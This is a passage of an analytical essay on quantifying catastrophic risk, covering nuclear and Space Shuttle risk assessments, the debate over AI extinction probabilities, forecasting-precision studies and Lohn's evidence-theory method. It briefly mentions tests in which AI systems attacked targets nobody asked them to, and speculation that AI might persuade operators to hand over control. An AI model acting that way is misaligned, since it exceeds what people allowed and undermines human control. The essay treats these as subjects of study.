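Accidents from causes that nobody modelled should still count against a calculated risk, because they do as much damage as any others. Benjamin and colleagues point out that Three Mile Island became a meltdown mainly because the control room had inadequate diagnostic equipment, which WASH-1400 had not considered, and that Chernobyl followed from operators' actions that no risk analysis of the time covered. If we left both out as exceptions, only Fukushima would remain, and one accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the original estimate. Benjamin and colleagues sensibly propose adding a margin to calculated risks for causes that analysts have missed or underrated.

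### One in a hundred or one in 100,000

The Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart during its launch in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

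The managers' figure did not come from a PRA. NASA had commissioned one during the Apollo programme, and it put the chance of landing a man on the moon and bringing him home safely below 5%. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) says that NASA's head feared the number would do irreparable harm if it became public, and ended the work. NASA then relied on engineering judgement and did not collect much of the data that a later PRA would have needed.

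NASA still had to produce some risk figures, because the Shuttle was due to launch a spacecraft that carried plutonium. For the first of these studies, analysts found that other solid-fuel rockets had failed between once in 34 and once in 59 launches. The committee overseeing the study assumed a failure rate of one in 1,000 for each of the Shuttle's boosters, with one in 10,000 as an alternative, arguing that the boosters were newer and better made. In 1985 a NASA study put the chance of a fracture in a booster's case or joints at one in 100,000. A failure much like this destroyed *Challenger* the next year. After the accident, NASA's chief engineer defended the same figure for the overall risk and added "that is our design objective", which means he was using a target as an estimate.

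The record of earlier rockets would have been a better guide. Feynman cited 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about one in 25, but thought one in 50 more reasonable for mature designs. The Shuttle had two boosters, so a failure rate of one in 50 for each would mean about one in 25 per flight. A booster failure destroyed a Shuttle on the 25th flight, although the match is a coincidence.

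NASA lost a second Shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003. Two losses in 135 flights is a rate of about one in 68. The table shows how likely such a record would be under several estimates of the risk per flight, assuming that risk stayed constant.

| Estimated chance of loss per flight | Source | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA managers | About 1 in a million |
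| 1 in 234 | Limited PRA, 1998 | 11% |
| 1 in 100 | NASA engineers | 39% |
| 1 in 78 | Study for NASA, 1988 | 52% |

The record practically rules out the managers' figure but doesn't show which of the others was best. A 95% interval for the true average rate runs from about one in 560 to one in 19. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the two later studies, because they described a Shuttle that NASA had already improved. The 1988 figure covered only the part of the flight before the Shuttle released its cargo.

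The risk fell over the course of the shuttle programme. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's final PRA and thirty years of experience to estimate the risk of earlier flights. Benjamin and colleagues report his result for the first flight as one in 12. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, repeats a newspaper's account of an internal NASA study that put the risk at one in 9 for each of the first nine flights, one in 10 for the next sixteen, and one in 90 by the end of the programme.

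If those early figures are right, the chance of completing 24 flights without a loss was only about 7%. Either NASA was lucky or the retrospective figures are somewhat too high, perhaps because analysts who know how two Shuttles were lost give those causes too much weight.

Hamlin also finds that the risk fell in steps after accidents, not steadily with each flight. It hardly changed over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with the largest dangers. It later rose by about 80%, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank and more debris began to hit the Shuttle. Even a careful estimate made before that change would have been out of date soon after it.

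### Finding the weakest part

PRA has a better record when engineers use it to look for weaknesses. Before WASH-1400, engineers concentrated on the rupture of a large pipe. Rasmussen's team showed that small breaks could matter more, and drew attention to human error, failures with a shared cause, and equipment that nobody had classed as important for safety. Later PRAs showed the danger of losing all electrical power at a plant. In 1988, more than twenty years before the tsunami at Fukushima, the NRC began to require every plant to withstand such a loss for a set time.

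This evidence comes mostly from the NRC, which has a stake in the method, and nobody can count the accidents that its rules prevented. But there is good reason to expect PRA to be better at this task. Suppose an analyst estimates the probability of one accident at 1 in 10,000 and of another at 1 in 100,000. If both estimates are ten times too low, the total is badly wrong, but the first accident still takes priority. An engineer can also inspect a suspected weak point without knowing its exact probability.

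A ranking still can't include a danger that the analysts have missed. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the actual risk just before *Challenger*'s last flight was about five times what a detailed PRA would have found at the time. About four-fifths of the risk would therefore have been missing from both the ranking and the total. Most of the missing risk came from the boosters' seals and from debris hitting the Shuttle, which caused the losses of *Challenger* and *Columbia*.

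Finding a weakness doesn't help if an organisation explains it away. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the space shuttle's boosters on flights before the Challenger accident. Officials noted that the gas had eroded the seals to only a third of the depth at which they would fail, and concluded that they had a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so the damage was a warning. Such reasoning by officials is hard to represent in a fault tree.

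Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, argue that human failings cause most launch failures. In 1999 a Titan rocket left a satellite in a useless orbit because somebody had entered a wrong exponent in its software, an error that reliable hardware would not have prevented. Staff missed the mistake in their checks, the tests used default values instead of the real ones, and launch staff who noticed something odd did not pursue it.

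Regulators also use PRA to find rules they can relax. The NRC loosened some requirements for controlling explosive gases after PRAs showed that the controls would do little good in the most important accidents. Using PRA this way is riskier than using it to add protection, because overestimating a danger may waste money on an extra generator, but underestimating one may lead a plant to remove a safeguard it needs.

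### How far the lessons apply to AI

Engineers who assessed the first nuclear plants could borrow data from similar equipment. Paté-Cornell notes that the US Navy's submarine reactors provided the best experience available. Neural networks have no comparable parts from which to borrow data. But developers can run an AI system millions of times, while NASA could launch the Shuttle only a few times a year. Developers could therefore collect better statistics on common failures than engineers could in either of the older fields.

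However, its designs change much faster. Cross and Vesely explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that PRAs underestimate the failures of new rockets because they usually describe a mature vehicle, after engineers have removed many of the early faults. Benjamin and colleagues find that a launch vehicle's chance of failure typically halves after about 40 flights. The initial gap between a rocket's actual and known risks depends on how it was developed. The early Soyuz family, which Soviet engineers developed hurriedly, was about ten times as likely to fail as its known risks suggested. The American Delta rocket had almost no such gap, because its designers started from an older rocket and replaced its unreliable parts.

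An AI company releasing a new model may be closer to the Soyuz case than the Delta one, even if its previous model was reliable, because retraining can change a system's behaviour throughout. Developers can still learn from small failures, but they could not redesign a system after a catastrophe that nobody survived.

AI can also involve opponents who adapt. Unlike a tsunami hitting a sea wall, criminals look for the weakest part of a company's defences. Suppose 800 criminals attack through one route and 200 through another, and 5% succeed on each, for a total of 50 successful attacks. If the company closes the first route and nobody adapts, ten successful attacks remain. If the 800 switch to the second route and 5% of them still succeed, the total remains 50. An analyst who treated these attacks like equipment failures would correctly identify the route with the most successful attacks but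 could greatly overestimate the benefit of closing it.

Multiplying the results of AI risk models by four or ten, as the nuclear record suggests, would not reliably correct them. Those factors describe reactors, and errors in AI models can run in either direction. SaferAI's cybercrime estimates, for example, leave out unforeseen kinds of attack, which would make them too low, but also assume that defenders do nothing new, which would make them too high. Without a record of losses, we can't tell which error is larger.

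## Do numerical probabilities give false precision?

Engineers could compare their estimates for reactors and rockets with later accidents. Nobody can do this for human extinction, and some critics think that putting a percentage on it misleads people. Narayanan and Kapoor make a detailed case for this view in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They ask readers to imagine the two of them announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. Nobody would accept the figure without asking for evidence. But people tend to trust a percentage more than the same opinion in words, even when the percentage is only a guess, because most probabilities come from some sound method.

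They object to governments relying on extinction probabilities, which is a narrower target than their title may suggest. They accept forecasts of AI's test scores and economic effects, and they don't mind extinction forecasts as academic work or as a help to private decisions. They also agree that a probability for a one-off event can make sense in principle. In their view, a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic with past cases, a theory or personal judgement, and none of these is good enough for extinction forecasts that guide policy.

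### Counting past cases

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that using a different set of records might change the estimate by about 20%, a difference an insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder to estimate because it is less clear which past events are similar. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, forecasters could compare its exit to failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. People have compared extinction from AI to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

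Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention an old reply to this kind of objection, which is that every event is unique in some way, depending on how we choose the reference class. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* makes a similar point about AI. Most technologies don't destroy the world, so we should start with a low probability that AI will. But AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts, so we can't just count technologies and treat AI as typical.

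Such a count settles little. In the first section, someone who knew nothing about a coin's bias saw ten heads in a row and gave the next toss an 11/12 chance of heads. By the same rule, if *n* technologies have arrived without causing extinction, the chance that the next one will is 1/(*n* + 2). Counting 50 major technologies, such as farming and gunpowder, gives about 2%, while counting 10,000 inventions gives about 0.01%. Alexander is right that we know something before we start, but we can't tell from history which list to use.

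Even a large set of past cases may not make an estimate reliable. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over fifty years. The death tolls follow a simple statistical curve, and extending it to the whole human population gives a three in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next fifty years. titotal advises against taking this number seriously, because the trend holds over about a thousandfold range of death tolls and the estimate extends it another ten-millionfold. If the curve bends down even slightly, the true probability could be a thousand times lower.

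### Calculating from a theory

Scientists can make a similar extrapolation for asteroids with more confidence, because they understand the physics. They have seen thousands of small impacts and can work out how much rarer large ones should be. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI has no comparable theory, because the unknowns are how technology will progress and how people will govern it. Some researchers have tried to predict when AI will match people by comparing the computing power it uses with the human brain's. Even if their predictions were right, we wouldn't know whether anyone could control such a system.

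Carlsmith's six premises have some of the structure of a theory, but he had to estimate their probabilities by judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor add that even a forecaster with a good model would have to guess the chance that the model was wrong. The same is true of reactor models, but regulators still find them useful.

A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that AI risk, unlike asteroid risk, has no clear baseline. We can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody intervenes, then ask how much a deflection programme would reduce it. With AI, there would be no risk if people did nothing, because nobody would build it. Companies also make their systems more controllable in order to sell them, so it is hard to say what "no safety effort" would mean. A government needs to know how much a law would change the risk, and a single P(doom) doesn't provide that. Gleave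 at least tried to address this by giving separate estimates for different levels of safety effort.

### Relying on judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that without past cases or a theory, extinction probabilities are "feelings dressed up as numbers". They looked at the reasons participants gave in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), where the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. Some participants thought AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold. Others thought it might look for resources in space and leave us alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch more credible than anyone else's.

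Alexander replies that a probability was never supposed to show how much someone knows, and that ordinary language doesn't show it either. Asked whether God exists, a great philosopher of religion and a teenager who has thought about it for two seconds might both say "I'm not sure". Anyone who wants to know how much thought went into an answer can ask.

Alexander is right about what a probability means, but Narayanan and Kapoor worry about how people read it. Many readers never ask what a number is based on. Alexander himself compares citing Yoshua Bengio's 20% chance of an AI catastrophe to citing climatologists' belief in global warming. He says that in both cases, we should look at the arguments because experts find them convincing. But climatologists largely agree with one another and AI experts do not, so one AI expert's number is much weaker evidence than a consensus.

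Alexander also claims that someone who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. That rule can't work for every question at once, because giving AI, a virus and an asteroid each a 50% chance of killing the last human this century would add up to 150%. Alexander's point is that nobody knows that little, but people do make a milder version of the mistake. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything about them, so he gives a 5% chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next fifty years. The scientific estimate is about one in 14,000, which is 700 times lower.

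Alexander's defence is stronger when he points to forecasters whose numbers have proved useful. When the forecasting team Samotsvety gives events a 17% chance, about 17% of them happen, and an oil trader who used its numbers would do better than one who guessed. But the team built that record on settled questions, so its estimate of a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100 may be less reliable. Alexander accepts that we should treat probabilities about AI as more tentative than those about politics.

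Some forecasters argue that policymakers should care less about the probability of extinction than about which events would change it. Numbers are useful here because they can expose contradictions. Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of extinction from AI at one in a million. She gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid, and says that after such an attack she would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. Her three numbers can't all be right, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is one in 100,000, ten times her original estimate. If she had called the risk "negligible" and said that an attack would make her "more worried", nobody could have caught the mistake.

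### Reasons the public can examine

A government that restricts people owes them an explanation, unlike someone who predicts the winner of a horse race. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a law against releasing AI models openly. Companies and users who benefit from open models would lose something, and they could fairly ask for a better reason than the median expert's estimate of 3%.

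A government could give a better justification than a bare number, though. It could point to tests in which AI systems attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, explain how such behaviour might lead to something worse, and let people judge the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to publish their evidence and methods. They praise the XPT for doing so, but think policymakers should ignore surveys that report only totals. Their principle is therefore a stronger objection to bare numbers than to estimates in general.

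Words can also make weak evidence look strong. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser recall that before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials gave the impression that they had reliable intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, when their judgements depended on circumstantial evidence and questionable informants. The official 2002 intelligence estimate introduced its claims with phrases such as "we judge" and "we assess", which gave readers little idea of how likely the claims were to be wrong.

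Narayanan and Kapoor's own example of a misleading number comes from Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. They say this is about a thousand times too high for the label. But if she had called the risk "fairly low", nobody would have noticed how much her idea of a low risk differed from theirs.

### Who has to prove what

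Most of the biases that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, such as worried people being more likely to enter the field, would make estimates too high. They explain in a footnote that they set aside reasons the estimates might be too low because the people using high estimates to argue for limits on freedom have the burden of proof.

This rule is reasonable when a restriction is burdensome and hard to undo, and when evidence will arrive before any serious harm. It is less convincing for a light requirement that a legislature could easily repeal, such as a duty to report dangerous incidents, or when harm might be sudden and permanent. Carlsmith expects smaller failures to give people time to respond, but Soares does not, so anyone who says it is safe to wait for better evidence is siding with Carlsmith.

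The rule also treats regulation as the only threat to people's freedom. If a company releases a dangerous system, the people it harms did not choose the risk. For this reason, governments often put the burden of proof on whoever creates a risk. For example, the owner of a nuclear plant has to show that the plant is safe before running it. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably say that nobody has shown AI to be dangerous enough for that treatment, but this is a judgement about the risk, so we can't settle the burden of proof before looking at the evidence.

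Unreliable estimates can't justify confidence that the risk is negligible either. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid this mistake by recommending policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would do some good even if the risk were negligible. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. When a commenter asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate that risk, Narayanan and Kapoor promised to make the argument in a later essay. That argument, like the case for restrictions, will have to rest on judgements about events that have never happened.

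The same reader suggested checking that policies would also help if the risk were high. Without that check, a government could choose policies that were harmless but far too weak.

### What rounding loses

Critics of numerical probabilities often prefer words, and *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) measured how much accuracy is lost by using them instead. The data came from forecasting tournaments that an American intelligence research agency ran between 2011 and 2015, in which 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of a broad category and compared the Brier scores before and after. With two categories, for instance, every forecast above 50% becomes 75% and every forecast below it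 becomes 25%.

Two categories are about as precise as saying "we judge that this will happen". Three categories match low, medium and high confidence, and seven match a list of phrases that American intelligence analysts use, from "remote" to "almost certain". The table shows how much the average Brier score worsened.

| Categories | Untrained people working alone | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
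|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 31% | 562% |
| 3 | 6% | 12% | 236% |
| 7 | 0.5% | 2% | 40% |

Rounding forecasts into seven categories reduced most people's accuracy very little, but it reduced the superforecasters' accuracy much more. Expressing their loss as a percentage makes it look larger than it was, because their scores were so good to begin with. If someone gives a 2% chance to an event that doesn't happen, her Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding her forecast to 25% raises her score to 0.0625, which is 156 times worse but still far better than the 0.25 she would get by saying 50%.

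The average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 probability categories, each about nine percentage points wide, according to a cautious statistical test. Alexander cites other studies in which even the last digit of a forecast like 23% made it more accurate. Neither finding would justify a figure like 45.11782%, which he gives as an example of an absurd forecast. Numeracy and education did not predict who benefited from precision, but an hour of training in probability did help.

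These results may not extend to AI catastrophe. Participants made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, while a forecast made in 2022 about the year 2100 covers a period about 375 times as long. Friedman and colleagues found that precision was also useful at the longer horizons in their data, but they acknowledge that they can't draw conclusions about forecasts over several years. Participants also saw many of their questions resolve, so they could learn from their mistakes.

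Most extinction estimates are also at the bottom of the scale. The lowest of seven equal categories runs from 0 to 14%, with a midpoint of 7%. Rounding to the midpoint would turn the XPT superforecasters' 0.38%, the AI experts' 3% and a sceptic's one in a million all into 7%, so verbal categories this wide would hide nearly all of the disagreement.

But the rounding study doesn't show that people can tell 0.38% from 3%, because such a small difference barely changes the Brier score. If the true probability is 0.38%, a forecast of 3% scores only 0.0007 worse on average. In the lowest category, rounding slightly improved the median score across all forecasters, probably because many had been too sure that things wouldn't happen. Superforecasters lost accuracy there, so some people can evidently use small probabilities well, at least on questions about the next few months. Barbara Mellers, a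 psychologist who worked on this research, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision "can be real", even though coarse scales lose information in geopolitical forecasting.

### How people read and write probabilities

Verbal estimates cause misunderstandings because readers and writers attach different numbers to the same words. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, President Kennedy's military chiefs privately put its chance of success at about 30%. In their report to him, they wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of success". According to Friedman, Baker and colleagues, the report's author meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. "High confidence" is similarly ambiguous because it could mean 70% or 90%.

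Official definitions only partly solve this problem. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) studied lists of probability phrases, including those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and of American and British intelligence bodies. People understood the official lists less well than lists based on evidence of how people interpret the phrases. A definition helps less if it conflicts with what readers already take a word to mean. The problem is worse for extinction, because "very unlikely" could reasonably describe both a 3% chance and a one-in-a-million chance.

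Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested whether numbers make readers too trusting. They gave 208 national security officials and 1,458 people recruited online short scenarios about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and military aid. Some saw probabilities in words, such as "likely", and others saw the matching number, such as 65%. The online readers who saw numbers supported the operations slightly less, by 0.45 points on a seven-point scale, whereas an illusion of rigour should have made them more willing to act. The officials showed no clear difference overall. Among a further 199 officials who read only about a hostage rescue, average support was 5.3 with words and 4.5 with numbers, and those who saw numbers were more willing to wait for more information.

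That is good evidence against the idea that numbers always make readers reckless. But the experiment compared numbers with words, not with an admission that nobody knows, which Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer. It also doesn't show what caution would mean for AI. A more cautious reader might support a pause in AI development, or oppose one because it seems drastic.

Numerical probabilities may have a worse effect on the people who produce them. In another experiment, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser asked officials and online participants 35 questions about foreign policy. Most were about facts, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Answering in numbers instead of words made people more overconfident, especially those who were least accurate. This may be because someone who is nearly certain starts at 100% and comes down only to 95%, while the same person answering in words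 might choose "very likely", which officially covers probabilities as low as 80%.

Using words instead of numbers would not eliminate overconfidence. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 security officials from more than forty countries, and found similar biases whether they used words or numbers. Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 58% of the time. Two minutes of training made the officials significantly less overconfident. But these were quick survey answers rather than considered analysis, and a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found that the analysts were underconfident.

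### Digits, ranges and evidence

People use "false precision" to describe three faults: a number has too many digits, its range is too narrow, or there is no good evidence behind it. Correcting one often does not correct the others.

The median estimate among the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, 9.15%, has too many digits. Nobody would make a different decision if it were 9.25%, so we can round it to 9%. Rounding to one or two significant figures is better than rounding to the nearest whole percentage. The XPT superforecasters' 0.38% can become 0.4%, but rounding it to 0% would wrongly imply that there is no risk.

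A range can be too narrow even when its endpoints are rounded. The bowtie preprint's 90% interval for the probability of losing control of AI ran from 11.3% to 14.4%. Writing this as 11% to 14% would make it look less precise, but it would still be too narrow because the simulation treated its inputs as independent.

The public's median estimate of 2% for extinction from AI is an example of a number with little evidence behind it. As titotal points out, the median was one in 30 million when the question asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". Rounding wouldn't help, because 2% already has only one digit. A range that included both answers would be too wide to be much use, since its top would be 600,000 times higher than its bottom.

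*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) distinguishes the probability that a claim is true from the analyst's confidence in that judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor's main complaint is about confidence, since they say that extinction forecasts lack a sound basis in evidence and that reasonable people disagree about them too widely. A forecaster can't fix this by changing the number, but she can say what the number is based on and what would change it. titotal thinks the uncertainty is so large that such estimates confuse people more than they inform them. That seems right about the public's 2%, but too harsh about Carlsmith's 5%, because readers can see where each part of his estimate came from and replace the parts they don't believe.

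## How can ignorance be expressed without a single probability?

Two people can both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 25% even though one has a great deal of evidence and the other almost none. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests using numbers that show this difference. Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, takes his method from evidence theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

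Lohn thinks ordinary probability often works for computer break-ins, which are common enough for analysts to collect statistics. Like Touzet and colleagues, he thinks the uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mostly ignorance. He mentions a study in which AI models recommended using tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. More simulations would make that figure more precise, but we still wouldn't know how a real crisis would develop or how far leaders would follow an AI's advice.

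### A die with three hidden faces

Lohn asks us to imagine a six-sided die of which we have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. We could describe the chance of rolling a star in three ways. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, which is 1/6 here because we know that at least one of the six faces has a star. Plausibility is what remains after we subtract the evidence against the claim from 1, which is 4/6 here because we know that two faces are blank. If we gave a single probability, it might be 1/3, because one of the three faces we have seen has a star.

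To describe an AI catastrophe in this way, Lohn uses three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. He calculates probability as

*p* = C/(C + N),

which leaves ignorance out. A probability of 25% can therefore stand for [0.25, 0.75, 0] or for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. The first expert claims to know everything relevant, and the Plausibility of catastrophe is only 0.25. The second has hardly any evidence either way, and the Plausibility is 0.997.

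The 25% comes from the concerned participants in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, while the sceptics said 0.1%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005. The concerned group's triplet could be [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] and the sceptics' [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5]. They would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they don't know. Lohn doesn't think the groups actually believed this, because their arguments suggest that the concerned group also saw more evidence for catastrophe, but nobody asked them about this. He wants policymakers to keep asking experts for probabilities, and also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against catastrophe.

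Lohn's formula for probability gives poor results when there is little evidence. An expert with slight evidence for catastrophe, none against it, and near-total ignorance, [0.001, 0, 0.999], would have a probability of 100%. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes instead gives about 50%. It also gives about 50% for [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which Lohn's formula puts at 25%. When nearly everything is unknown, the probability depends mostly on how we convert the triplet.

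Plausibility is also high for anything we know little about. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes would have to give a giant eruption at Yellowstone a Plausibility of 1. Lohn says high Plausibility figures for AI might lead governments to act more aggressively. But a government that ranked threats by Plausibility would put the ones it had studied least near the top.

### Combining two experts

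Suppose one expert is 15% confident that an AI catastrophe will occur and another is 20% confident. Lohn uses these figures to show that the result of combining their views depends on what the other 85% and 80% mean.

If they mean ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Each expert is like a witness who is either reliable or tells us nothing. The claim has no support only if both witnesses are unreliable, which has a probability of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, so the combined Belief is 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. Neither expert offers evidence against catastrophe, so the Plausibility is 1.

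If the remainders mean certainty of no catastrophe, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. Multiplying them gives 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe, 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe, and 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29 for conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so Belief is 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. Plausibility is the same because no ignorance remains. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.32.

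Lohn also tries an intermediate case, where the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable. The analyst multiplies each expert's certainties by 0.3 and assigns the remaining 0.7 to ignorance, which gives [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] for one expert and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7] for the other.

| What the 85% and 80% mean | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| No catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
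| No catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| No catastrophe, experts 30% reliable | Dempster's | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| No catastrophe, experts 30% reliable | Yager's | 0.076 | 0.59 |

The two rules nearly agree in the last case because there is little conflict. Trusting the experts less also raises Belief in catastrophe, from 0.042 to 0.078 under Dempster's rule, because it weakens their evidence against catastrophe too.

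Experts who say 15% and 20% produce a combined figure of 4.2%, which is lower than either estimate. This happens because, when there is no ignorance, Dempster's rule gives the same answer as ordinary probability theory with a starting probability of 50%. From that starting point, both estimates are evidence against catastrophe, so together they lower the probability further. But if both experts started at 1%, and separate pieces of evidence raised one to 15% and the other to 20%, ordinary probability theory would give a combined figure of 81%. An analyst who doesn't know where the experts started can't tell which combined figure is right.

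Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. If ten experts each give [0.15, 0, 0.85], the combined Belief is 0.80. That might be reasonable if each had discovered something different, but not if all ten had read the same paper. For experts judging the same evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which takes a kind of geometric average and would keep the combined Belief at 0.15. AI risk researchers read much of the same work, so pooling is often the safer choice, though the best estimate probably lies between the two results.

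### A patient with two diagnoses

Dempster's rule can give absurd results when experts disagree strongly. *Zadeh Example*, a guide to a statistics package, works through a case from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a tumour. The doctors agree only on the tumour, with a weight of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and scales the 0.0001 up to 1. The rule therefore makes the tumour certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

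Yager's rule avoids this by giving the tumour a Belief of 0.0001 and assigning everything else to ignorance. But each of the three diagnoses then has a Plausibility of at least 0.9999, which is no help in choosing a treatment.

The paradox depends on each doctor completely ruling out the other's favoured diagnosis. If each doctor moves one percentage point from their own favoured diagnosis to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives the tumour a Belief of only 1.5%, and meningitis and concussion 49% each. An analyst who uses the rule to combine AI experts' estimates should be wary of any expert who claims to have no ignorance, because a very small change to such an answer can change the result greatly.

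### What Belief measures

*Reasoning with Belief Functions* (Pearl, 1990) argues that the Belief assigned to a claim is the probability that the evidence proves it, whereas people making decisions usually need the probability that it is true. In Pearl's example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and she will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter guesses by tossing a coin, so Paul's chance of winning the money is 50% whichever sandwich she made.

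Paul's Belief that he will win is zero, because neither heads nor tails guarantees a win while the filling is unknown. If he learns the filling, one side of the coin does guarantee a win, so his Belief rises to 0.5 whether the sandwich is ham or turkey. If Paul acted on Belief, he might pay Mary to reveal the filling, even though the answer could not change his chances of winning.

Pearl also denies that the gap between Belief and Plausibility reliably measures ignorance. Suppose one of three prisoners is guilty, each with probability 1/3. The first asks the jailer to name one of the others who is innocent, and the jailer names the second. If the first prisoner is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and we don't know how he would have chosen. Depending on his habits, the probability that the first prisoner is guilty is now anywhere from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule gives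 both Belief and Plausibility as exactly 1/2, so the gap disappears even though we still don't know the jailer's habits.

Pearl sees one good use for Belief, which is to record what a piece of evidence adds before we combine it with everything else we know. On his account, evidence that supports a claim to degree *s*, and doesn't count against it at all, multiplies the odds by 1/(1 − *s*). The two experts' combined Belief of 0.32 would multiply the odds of catastrophe by 1/0.68, or about 1.5, so someone who had started at 1% would move only to about 1.5%. A policymaker who heard that Belief in catastrophe was 32% would probably assume the risk was much higher.

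Lohn acknowledges that no combination rule is always best and that some results are paradoxical. He also concedes that experts may find Belief and Plausibility as hard to estimate accurately as probability. They might do worse than with probabilities, which they have had more practice estimating, or better if the reliability of a source is easier to judge than the claim itself. He says his main aim is to help people think and communicate more clearly about risk, rather than to improve accuracy. His two extra questions could help with that even if nobody used Dempster's rule. But if an expert answers with a Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997, almost nothing that happens could contradict the answer.

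### Giving a range

A range of probabilities can express ignorance. In *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Sentz and Ferson (2002) describe a system that failed because of one of three components. An expert gives component A a 0.3 probability of being the cause and knows nothing about B and C. Analysts often split the remaining 0.7 equally, giving B and C 0.35 each, but the expert's knowledge doesn't support such precise figures. With ranges, B and C would each have a probability between 0 and 0.7, and the two probabilities would add up to 0.7.

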